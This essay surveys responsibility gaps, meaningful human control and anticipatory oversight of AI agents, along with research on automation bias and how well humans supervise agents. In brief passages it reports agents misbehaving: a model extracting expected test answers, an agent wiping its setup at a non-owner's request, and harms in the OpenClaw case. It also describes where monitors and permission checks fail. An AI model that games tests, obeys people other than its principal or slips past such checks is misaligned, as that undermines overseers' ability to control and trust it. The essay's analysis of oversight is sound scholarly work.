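They propose control gaps in place of responsibility gaps. An agent has a control gap if its actual control over its actions falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine, should imitate. A drunk driver has a control gap because drink has made him an unacceptable danger to others, whereas a sober driver dazzled by the sun may cause an equally terrible accident without having one. The people who design, make and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gaps.

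This proposal lets one look for a control gap before anybody gets hurt. The wholesaler whose agent paid the wrong firm could have noticed that the agent could send £18,000 to a near match without anyone checking the name. But the proposal does not determine how much risk is acceptable, so it needs the same standards of care that Simpson and Müller took for granted. It also does not determine which of the five parties should have closed the gap. If all five had met their duties and the agent had still done harm, there would be no control gap and nobody to blame.

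### Too many people to answer

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener claims that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. By responsibility he means answerability, the duty to give others an explanation or justification of one's conduct. His central claim is that people are "strictly" answerable for a harm, even if they are not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Strict liability in law does not require fault either, but it can lead to punishment or an order to pay compensation, whereas strict answerability requires only an explanation or justification.

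Kiener illustrates this with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver had a duty to guard against hitting people. If the child's parents ask him what happened, he cannot just say that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did everything he could and failed. Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. For example, a parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today but didn't manage it should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver cannot undo the child's death, but answering to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do.

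In one of Kiener's AI examples, an engineer, Carol, writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes on a foggy day, and neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that both people are answerable for the whole crash, because one person's contribution does not excuse another's. So are the testers, interface designers, safety consultants and regulators who contributed. It would be impractical to question them all and arbitrary to pick out a few. He suggests that volunteering helps here, because someone who openly takes responsibility allows others to hold them answerable without injustice.

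The obvious objection is that this does not answer Matthias's question. He asked who is to blame, and many people can owe an explanation without any of them deserving blame. Kiener anticipates this objection. He says that a gap exists only if blame is both absent and needed, and he challenges his opponents to show what blame would add once people reliably answer for their part in a harm. Blame may still follow if their answers reveal a fault.

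Santoni de Sio and Mecacci offer some of what he asks for. They think that the prospect of blame gives people a reason to be careful, and that blame expresses a society's commitment to its rules. Having to face a victim's family may also encourage care, but probably less so when a hundred people share the task and each can truthfully describe a tiny contribution. Kiener also accepts that answering does not require a detailed account of what happened. Carol can assure the family that she tested the software properly and still be unable to tell them why the car accelerated, which they may well want to know.

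### Would it matter if nobody were to blame?

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that a responsibility gap would do less damage than people fear. If the purpose of blame is to prevent the next accident, a programmer who repairs the system may achieve that without anyone being punished. Other practices, such as funerals, can also affirm the victim's worth, if that is the purpose. Both points are fair but limited. Fear of blame is one reason companies pay for repairs. And families often want to hear that the person who died was wronged, which a funeral does not tell them, though it would be false if nobody did wrong.

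John Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are welcome because they can ease tragic choices, in which every option is morally bad. Suppose a hospital has one available ventilator and two patients who will die without it. The doctor who chooses may feel guilty for years, and the dead patient's family may blame her. Handing the decision to a machine could spare her some of that guilt and blame. Danaher did not claim that people should hand over every hard decision.

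The best reply is that a human still makes the choice. Somebody decided whether the machine should favour the younger patient or the one more likely to survive, and the family can reasonably ask who decided and why. The hospital could also spare the doctor the decision without AI, by having a committee decide or by drawing lots. Most of the harms that AI agents have caused so far, such as the deletion of a company's backups, do not look like tragic choices that a person would otherwise have had to make.

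### What "No One to Blame" shows

*No One to Blame*, the August 2026 paper on the OpenClaw case, argues that some arrangements rule out accountability altogether, a stronger claim than most of this literature makes. Nguyen and colleagues drew their 20 conditions from 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Some conditions are familiar, such as opaque models and the problem of many hands. Another is "nominal responsibility", where the person responsible on paper has no authority to intervene.

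Nguyen and colleagues argue from the premise that anything accountable must be able to justify its conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. They compare being accountable to being a company director, a status that institutions give only to those they expect to be capable of the role. An AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse, and they think better engineering will not change this. They conclude that no arrangement could make the system itself accountable.

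Most philosophers in the debate would accept that about present-day systems, but it does not follow that no human is accountable. One of the paper's interviewees makes the familiar comparison with a dog. If it bites you, you sue its owner. A dog does not create an accountability gap as long as somebody can find its owner. The argument therefore also needs the premise that no suitable human is available.

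In the OpenClaw case, a human was to blame. Nguyen and colleagues write that the operator could have prevented the agent's behaviour. Nobody could identify the operator for over a week, but *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes a failure to find the responsible person from a responsibility gap. If you step in chewing gum on the pavement, whoever dropped it is to blame even if you never learn who it was.

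The paper allows for this. It places the conditions on a scale, with the machine's incapacity at the far end. Most of the others fall somewhere before it, where new rules or different incentives could in principle restore accountability. The paper also tests its 20 questions on only one system, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as the most autonomous publicly documented one, so the high score may partly reflect their choice of case. It gives good evidence that accountability can fail badly in practice, but not for the stronger claim in its title.

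### Which gaps remain?

Whether there is a culpability gap depends most on one's theory of blame. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) connects the dispute to an older one about "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and indignation. Some philosophers think that what a person knew, intended and controlled determines whether resentment is appropriate. Others think that our practices of resenting and forgiving come first, and that being responsible means having a place in those practices. On the first view, a careful developer whose system does unforeseeable harm is not to blame, however angry the victims are. The second view leaves more room for society to change whom it holds responsible, for example by expecting whoever profits from an AI agent to take responsibility for what it does.

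On either view, the gap is smaller than Matthias thought. Someone is usually to blame if a person deployed a system carelessly or ignored a foreseeable kind of harm. The remaining cases are harms of a kind that no one could have foreseen, and harms from risks that were reasonable to take. Whether to call these gaps or just accidents depends on how much weight one gives to the feeling that somebody ought to be to blame.

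Part of the moral accountability gap remains. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who contributes to a harm without fault owes anyone an answer. Kiener says they do. David Shoemaker, whose theory Kiener opposes, says the lorry driver is not answerable because the accident does not reflect his judgement. But no theory of blame will help the doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to her patient.

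None of these objections removes the gaps in public accountability and active responsibility, because neither gap depends on whether anyone is to blame. A person who loses her benefits and cannot get an explanation is still owed one, even if every programmer was careful. The manager who thinks that privacy is not her concern is failing in a duty before any harm occurs. If harm does follow, she may well be to blame because she should have known better, in which case her failure leaves no gap in culpability.

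## What is human control when nobody approves each step?

When an AI agent causes harm, the blame often falls on choices people made before it started work, such as letting it pay almost £20,000 without approval. People can also control an agent at that stage, by deciding what it may do and when it must check with them. How much control this gives them depends on how well their decisions fit cases they haven't seen yet.

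### In, on and over the loop

Engineers describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches the system act and can step in. Singh and Szajnfarber's recent classification adds a person over the loop, who sets the system's goals and limits but does not follow its individual actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of control "anticipatory oversight" and works out what it requires.

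Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an agent to order stock. With a pharmacist in the loop, no order goes out until she has read it, so she can stop any mistake she recognises. But the agent can work only as fast as she reads, and its orders wait overnight. With the pharmacist on the loop, orders go out at once and she cancels the bad ones she notices in time. This avoids the delay but requires her constant attention, and she cannot stop an order that the supplier fills within a minute. If she is over the loop, she might bar the agent from ordering controlled drugs or spending more than £500 on any item. An enforced limit stops every such order at any hour and takes her perhaps an hour to set up. But it does not stop mistaken orders that fall within the limits, such as £400 of sun cream in November.

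One person can hold several of these positions. If the pharmacist tells the agent to ask her about any order above £500, she is over the loop when she writes the rule and in the loop whenever the agent asks. Baum and colleagues want this combination. They accept that people must sometimes intervene while an agent is working, but want rules written in advance to determine when.

They argue that intervention alone cannot control an agent. Approving each action removes the autonomy that was the reason for using an agent. Checking only the overall results, say in a monthly report, preserves the autonomy but reveals some harms too late to prevent them.

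### Sheridan's five functions

Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the ten-level scale for undersea equipment, also divided the supervision of an automated process into five functions. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the computer what to do, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. In the chemists' example, the pharmacist plans when she decides that no shop may run out of insulin, and she teaches when she writes this into the agent's instructions. She learns when she sees, after a month, that the agent ignores bank holidays, and she corrects it.

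Monitoring is the hardest of the supervisor's five tasks to do well for long, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies. It also becomes less practical as the agent does more, because an agent whose every step is followed can work only as fast as the supervisor can follow. Baum and colleagues conclude that most of the supervisor's work has to move to planning and teaching before the agent starts and to learning after it finishes. The supervisor still intervenes, but something other than a watching human has to trigger the intervention.

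Managers already supervise staff this way. Baum and colleagues cite the management writer Peter Drucker, who held that a manager sets goals and constraints, leaves the subordinate to work, and assesses the result. This works partly because managers can ask employees whether they see why something matters, and because employees learn a firm's unwritten rules from their colleagues. An AI agent may know a lot about offices in general from its training, but it has no experience of working in this one, and it may explain well why something matters without acting accordingly. The person who delegates to an agent therefore has to write down much of what a new colleague would pick up.

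### Meaningful human control and autonomous weapons

The idea that control must be "meaningful" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. A person activates such a weapon, which then selects and attacks a target using sensor data and a preset target description. Nobody approves the strike, and *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) points out that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

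*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists three objections to autonomous weapons. Machines may be unable to tell civilians from combatants or to judge whether an attack is proportionate. It may be wrong to let a machine decide who dies, however well it decides. And after a war crime there may be nobody to hold responsible. Better technology could answer only the first objection, and it might worsen the third if commanders came to rely on machines they understood less. The campaign group Article 36 brought the objections together in the principle that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of lethal force. Many governments and scholars accepted this principle, and the lack of a detailed definition made it easier to accept.

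More than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has not produced a treaty. The convention, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member countries can block a decision. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) names the five that voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

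Its review conference in Geneva ended with a compromise on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026), a group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Before the conference, the group had agreed on elements of such an instrument, but not on its legal status.

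Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but governments disagree about whether it is enough. The United Kingdom has told the UN that it sees no gap, a position quoted in *What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, a discussion tool made with the British defence laboratory Dstl. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. The United Kingdom is right that a commander using any weapon must already distinguish civilians from combatants. But that duty does not specify how well the commander must be able to predict the weapon's behaviour, which a rule on human control would have to settle.

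### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to supply the missing definition. They first explain why having a person in the loop is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is a necessary part of the process, but has no information with which to decide otherwise. Someone with plenty of information may still lack the time to use it, or may misunderstand what the system can do.

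Their account adapts a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people have the control needed for responsibility if the process that produces their actions responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe phobia of open spaces fails the first requirement if they see every reason to help someone lying in the street but still can't go out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements, which they call tracking and tracing, to a larger process that includes machines as well as people.

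A system satisfies the tracking condition if its behaviour follows the relevant human reasons. The test is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what the system would have done in other circumstances. For a reason R that counts in favour of an action, it has two parts:

1. If R applied, the system would perform the action.
2. If R did not apply, the system would not perform it.

Both must hold across a wide range of situations, so a record of good results is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well because most of the wolves in its pictures stood in snow and it had learned to look for snow, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

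The wholesaler's agent, which paid Northgate Interiors instead of Northgate Joinery, fails the same test. It passes the first part, because it would have paid Northgate Interiors if the wholesaler had owed that firm the money. It fails the second, because it paid Northgate Interiors even though the wholesaler owed it nothing. The agent's earlier payments may all have been correct, but only because the records had the right name each time.

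No AI system passes such a test in every conceivable case, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody must set a reliability threshold for each purpose. Their definition leaves open what that threshold is and whose reasons count. A system can meet the definition without following its operator if it responds to the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers or legislators. Meaningful human control also does not make a system good, since the people in control may have bad aims.

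The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects. The name comes from cases in which responsibility traces back to an earlier moment, like that of the driver with epilepsy. With machines, it may also trace back to someone else. Airliners have systems that steer them away from a collision, and in a split-second emergency pilots normally leave the decision to these systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that pilots must check beforehand that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make such checks possible. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if those people did their part badly, the responsibility may be theirs.

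This condition requires one person who both knows where a model tends to fail and is answerable for its mistakes. A contract cannot ensure this by itself. Terms of use can make a medical receptionist answerable for a model's mistakes even if only the developer's staff know where it tends to fail. The condition may be hard to meet with a general-purpose agent, because its developer and user each know only part of what matters.

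Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat meaningful human control as one of four ways to close a control gap, alongside safety engineering, social control and building machines that are themselves moral agents. The wholesaler's bank could refuse transfers above £5,000 to any account that the firm has not used for a year. This rule would block some legitimate payments and would not closely match anyone's reasons, but it would work even if the agent had misunderstood everything.

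### Near and distant reasons

In 2016 a car that was driving itself mistook a large white lorry for part of the sky, and the crash killed its driver. The car would presumably have slowed if he had braked in time, so in one sense it responded to his reasons. But he also had the more general aim of arriving alive, and the car didn't serve that aim once he had stopped paying attention.

Later work on meaningful human control distinguishes proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now, from distal reasons, such as the plan to get home safely. Distal reasons are broader and further in time from the action, and they include values, social norms and professional commitments. A car can follow every proximal reason and still fail to follow the distal ones. The distinction also explains how more automation can mean more human control. A car that pulls over when its driver stops responding takes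 a decision away from him, but it still serves his plan to get home safely.

Distal reasons matter more for an AI agent because nobody forms an intention about most of its steps. Each step may be sensible on its own while the series goes against what the principal wants. Baum and colleagues therefore ask how a principal can make distal reasons available to the agent before it starts.

### A secretary agent and its agenda

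Baum and colleagues give the example of a research group head who has an agent manage her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. Before it starts, she writes a "normative agenda", their term for an explicit record of the conditions under which she delegates this work. The agenda contains four kinds of content. The entries in the right-hand column are invented.

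| Content | What it settles | Her first version |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what takes priority | Answer routine mail within a day; existing commitments come before new requests |
| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, tools, data and people are in or out of bounds | The agent may decline meetings and send papers to researchers who ask; it may not commit money |
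| Considerations | Values and norms for cases that the rules do not decide | Be courteous to collaborators; respect the university's confidentiality policy |
| Escalation triggers | When the agent must stop and ask her | Complaints, unknown senders, and requests it does not understand |

Much of this comes with her roles as a supervisor of students, a member of a university and a recipient of research funding, so she does not have to invent it all. Those roles can conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day a report to the funder is due. Most entries also have exceptions. She may normally refuse journalists she doesn't know, but not an old collaborator who now writes for a newspaper. Baum and colleagues therefore want the agenda to record reasons that other reasons can outweigh, not just fixed rules.

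Baum and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mechanism that can make an agent follow its agenda. Alignment shapes the agent's dispositions, so that it tends, for example, to treat unpublished work as confidential. Internal containment restricts the agent from within its software, for instance with a separate module that checks each proposed action. External containment sets limits outside the agent that don't depend on its cooperation, such as a mail server that blocks files from the manuscripts folder, or a monitor that halts the agent and calls a human. It is the most useful of the three against a stranger who talks the agent into something, but the least sensitive to exceptions. *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?* compares such limits to those on a dog, which may run free inside a walled yard or stay on a lead that its handler can shorten.

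The agenda then cycles through three phases. In the specification phase, the principal writes or revises it, which covers Sheridan's planning and teaching. In the runtime phase, the agent works, and people intervene when a trigger requires it. In the inspection phase, the principal reads what the agent did and learns from it. After reading a week of the agent's decisions, she may realize that she cares about something she never wrote down.

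### What each kind of review misses

Some invented figures illustrate what this arrangement saves and misses. The agent handles 40 messages an hour, or 1,600 in a 40-hour week, and the group leader needs one minute to check each. Each week, 16 messages (1 per cent) contain a mistake that matters, and the agent escalates 80 (5 per cent).

| Arrangement | Her time per week | Mistakes in single messages | Patterns across messages |
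|---|---|---|---|
| She approves everything | 26 hours 40 minutes | She can catch all 16 if she stays alert | Easy to miss, because each decision looks reasonable |
| She reads only what the agent escalates | 1 hour 20 minutes | She sees 12 if the triggers pick out three-quarters of the mistakes, and about 1 if they are no better than chance | Missed, unless a trigger counts them |
| She also inspects the records for half an hour on Fridays | 1 hour 50 minutes | As above, though she may find more after the event | Likely to be found, up to a week late |

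Approving everything takes two-thirds of her working week, so the agent would save her little time. Escalation takes one-twentieth of that time, but the saving is worthwhile only if the triggers select the right messages, and an agent won't escalate mistakes it is confident about.

Baum and colleagues give an example of a pattern that both kinds of review can miss. The agent refuses meetings because the slots are taken, and over a week most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. Suppose it refuses 14 out of 20 students but only 4 out of 20 journalists and collaborators. Someone who approves messages one at a time sees 14 sensible refusals scattered among 1,600 messages. On Friday, a table of refusals by type of sender shows that the agent refused 70 per cent of the students and 20 per cent of the others. The group leader adds to the agenda that students come first,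 and that the agent must ask her before it refuses a seventh student in one week.

The refused students can still have their meetings the following week. The harm in the second example is harder to repair. Colleagues ask for an unpublished manuscript, and the agent sends it to half a dozen of them, each time for a reason that seems good enough. Friday's inspection will reveal this too, but she cannot get the copies back. Inspection therefore suits harms that build up slowly and that she can reverse. Where a single action could do lasting damage, she needs a boundary or a trigger from the start, even a crude one that sometimes interrupts her unnecessarily.

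### Four kinds of failure

Baum and colleagues classify failures by where in the cycle they arise. In a specification failure, the principal leaves out something that her role required, as the group leader did with her students. In a translation failure, she writes it down, but the system does not turn it into a form the agent can use. The settings page might accept only absolute rules, or her revision might never reach the running agent. In a compliance failure, the agent has the instruction and acts against it. In an inspection failure, nobody properly compares the agent's conduct with the agenda.

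This classification also allocates responsibility. The principal answers for a poor agenda and careless inspection. The provider answers for failures in translation and compliance, and for records that nobody could reasonably read. As in Kiener's account, several parties may each have to answer in full for the same harm, and the principal must answer even if nobody was at fault.

The *Agents of Chaos* experiment shows that the classification can be difficult to apply. When Ash wiped its email set-up at Natalie's request, its files already named Chris as its owner. If Chris should have written that only he could approve a reset, this was a specification failure and he must answer for it. If naming an owner should have been enough, it was a compliance failure, and whoever built the system should be asked to explain it. In a dispute, principals will say that the agent ignored a clear instruction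 and providers will say that the instruction was vague, but a written agenda at least gives both sides a text to refer to.

### Is this enough control?

An agenda can create an illusion of control. An organisation can keep agendas, inspection records and revisions that have no effect on what its agents do but may still satisfy an auditor. Baum and colleagues admit that their proposal cannot prevent this, though they think it makes the pretence easier to detect. One way to detect it, suggested by the tracking condition, is for an auditor to change an entry in the agenda, send the agent some test messages and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If it doesn't, the agenda is not controlling the agent. A separate check is needed on whether the people who sign the inspection records actually read them, and the evidence on how people review automated work gives reason to doubt that they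 do.

No agenda is complete, and Baum and colleagues don't expect one to be. They rely on repeated inspection to fill the gaps. That is reasonable for an agent that handles one person's mail, because similar cases come up every week. It is less reassuring for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer, since each new task may bring problems that no earlier inspection could have revealed. The more general the agent, the more its principal depends on broad boundaries, which also block useful work.

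Moral luck is the philosophers' term for cases in which the blame people receive depends on things outside their control. Two group leaders might write the same agenda with equal care, but only one of them receives an unusual request that the agenda doesn't cover, and her agent leaks a manuscript. Baum and colleagues say that their approach shifts this luck from whether the agent happens to act well to whether the agenda happens to anticipate the cases that come up. They hold that the unlucky leader need not be to blame, because she can show that her ignorance was reasonable. This is fair to her in principle, but she is still the only one of the two whom anybody will question. Reviewing agendas before anything goes wrong would treat the two more equally.

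The hardest objection concerns whose reasons the agent should follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave this open, while Baum and colleagues answer that it should follow the reasons the principal has because of her roles. This covers the students, since a supervisor has duties to them. It is less clear how it protects a stranger whose medical details are in a forwarded message. One could argue that anyone who runs an agent has duties to strangers, as a driver has to pedestrians, but something other than the principal's own agenda would have to determine what those duties are. The university or the funder may also have imposed parts of the agenda that she would not have chosen. Baum and colleagues want the people affected to be able to challenge what an agent does, but acknowledge that this requires recognised standing and resources that their proposal cannot provide.

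Their analysis of responsibility is also limited to a single human principal. It does not yet cover agents that negotiate with each other, several people who share oversight, or an institution acting as the principal. This leaves out a large part of commercial use, including the wholesaler's payment, which involved five parties. Each party might have written a sensible agenda that the others did not see.

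Even for a single principal, the technology may not be ready. Baum and colleagues require that a system can represent reasons together with their exceptions, that a human can read its records and compare them with the agenda, and that revisions take effect quickly and reliably. A million machine-readable justifications would fail the second requirement, however accurate they were. Baum and colleagues think that current agents do not meet these requirements in any demanding sense. They conclude that if high-risk uses need anticipatory oversight, organisations should postpone those uses until systems can meet the requirements. They leave open whether going ahead would also breach the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight.

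## How well do people oversee automated systems in practice?

Even when an agent's agenda is written before it starts, somebody still needs to read what the agent escalates and check its records afterwards. Lawmakers also rely on human oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world on human oversight of the algorithms that public bodies use. The European Union's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system.

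Green found that these policies rarely cite evidence that people can provide the oversight required of them, and most of the research he reviewed suggested that people cannot do so reliably. He also thought the policies did harm, because a requirement for human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to buy and later allows the vendor and the agency to blame the junior official who accepted the result. Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before it uses the algorithm. The algorithms he discusses mostly make one prediction about one person, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which is easier to check than an hour of an AI agent's work.

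### Do people improve on the AI?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI systems performed alone and together. In over 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, roughly as an overseer would.

The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. Combinations of humans and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second figure averages two opposite effects. The combination did better than either alone when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

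One team tested people on two tasks with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. People classified pictures of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help, which was better than either did alone. When they had to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with help, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

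In October 2026, the same team repeated its review for generative AI, covering 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This pattern agrees with the earlier review, but the exact figures are less certain. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, with the researchers checking 30 papers at each stage.

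If this pattern holds, human review will lower average performance in more and more tasks as AI systems improve. But average performance is a poor measure of how well reviewers prevent rare disasters. A reviewer who makes ten small wrong corrections but prevents one catastrophe might score poorly in such an experiment and still be well worth having.

Human oversight also helped in studies of agents that operate a browser or a computer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, that performed better with a person in the loop than alone. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested manipulative web pages, such as those with hidden terms or unfavourable default settings. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped the task as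 soon as the agent did something unexpected. But eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system whose suggestions were sometimes wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

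Training or background may reduce the bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people abandoned their own identification to follow incorrect advice from an AI system. The rate was 9.0 per cent among the general public and 3.9 per cent among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. These participants had already formed a view before the AI contradicted them, which people supervising an agent usually haven't done. The more common danger for supervisors is failing to notice a mistake at all, and the experiment did not test this.

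A reliable system makes the problem worse. If people almost never find errors when they check, they can reasonably spend their attention elsewhere, and if nothing bad follows, this becomes a habit. The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called it "learned carelessness". To see how much it can matter, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 1 per cent of them are harmful.

| Situation (invented figures) | Harmful actions | Share the reviewer catches | Harmful actions that get through |
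|---|---|---|---|
| A new, alert reviewer | 10 | Half | 5 |
| The same reviewer after weeks without incident | 10 | A tenth | 9 |
| The same tired reviewer, with an agent that makes half as many mistakes | 5 | A tenth | 4.5 on average |

In the last row, the agent is twice as safe as it was at the start, but almost as much harm gets through because the reviewer has stopped looking. That lapse is also hard to detect from the approvals, since a reviewer who approved all of the original 1,000 actions without reading them would have been right 99 per cent of the time.

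### Do users read what they approve?

Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and has published data on how people supervise it. At the time of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it run with all actions approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.)

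Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set longer tasks, which leaves more time to interrupt. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures cannot show whether users stepped in when they needed to.

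When customers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to spot. Anthropic classified 0.8 per cent of actions as irreversible, or about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million. It used a Claude model to make these classifications, and the model had no access to checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

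A later experiment tested directly whether people notice danger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks and decided whether to approve each command the agent requested. Partway through each session, the vendor running the study replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses an AI model to judge each command blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

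The human refusals added almost nothing to the automated check. Testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, which now uses the automated check by default for most subscribers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but a mistake in the test environment would have had no consequences for them, and people may take more care with their own files. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour. He points out that the automated check still missed 11 per cent of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

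Data from ordinary use suggest that how well people oversee an agent depends on what they are asked to review. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of requests to carry out a single action, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them before starting. Most single actions are harmless, so a high approval rate is not evidence of carelessness, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Still, a user who rejects a plan has probably read it. This gives some support to moving human control to the planning stage.

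Smaller studies suggest why review afterwards is also difficult. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that software developers who use agents set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. They had trouble reviewing agent-written code, and some treated passing the tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That is risky with a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR caught extracting the expected answers to its tests. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), based on interviews and observations of 12 people, found that users could describe paying less attention but might not recognise it as it happened.

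In many uses, automated systems produce more than people could read, even with perfect concentration. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (reported in Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The monitoring systems can also make mistakes, so somebody has to decide how far to trust them.

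### The moral crumple zone

A company can appoint a human overseer who can do very little. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares a human operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and the companies behind it rather than the human.

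One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with confusing instrument readings. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude.

### The death in Tempe

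The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is a less clear-cut case. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when the car hit her. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the automated system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each change disrupted its prediction of where she was going. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. When the system finally detected an emergency, a feature meant to prevent false alarms delayed its response by a second. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

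Vasquez was looking down at her phone for much of the journey, and the police found that the phone had been streaming a television programme. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately and for doing too little to keep its operators from becoming complacent. Uber had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one. Its managers could review recordings of operators at work but rarely did.

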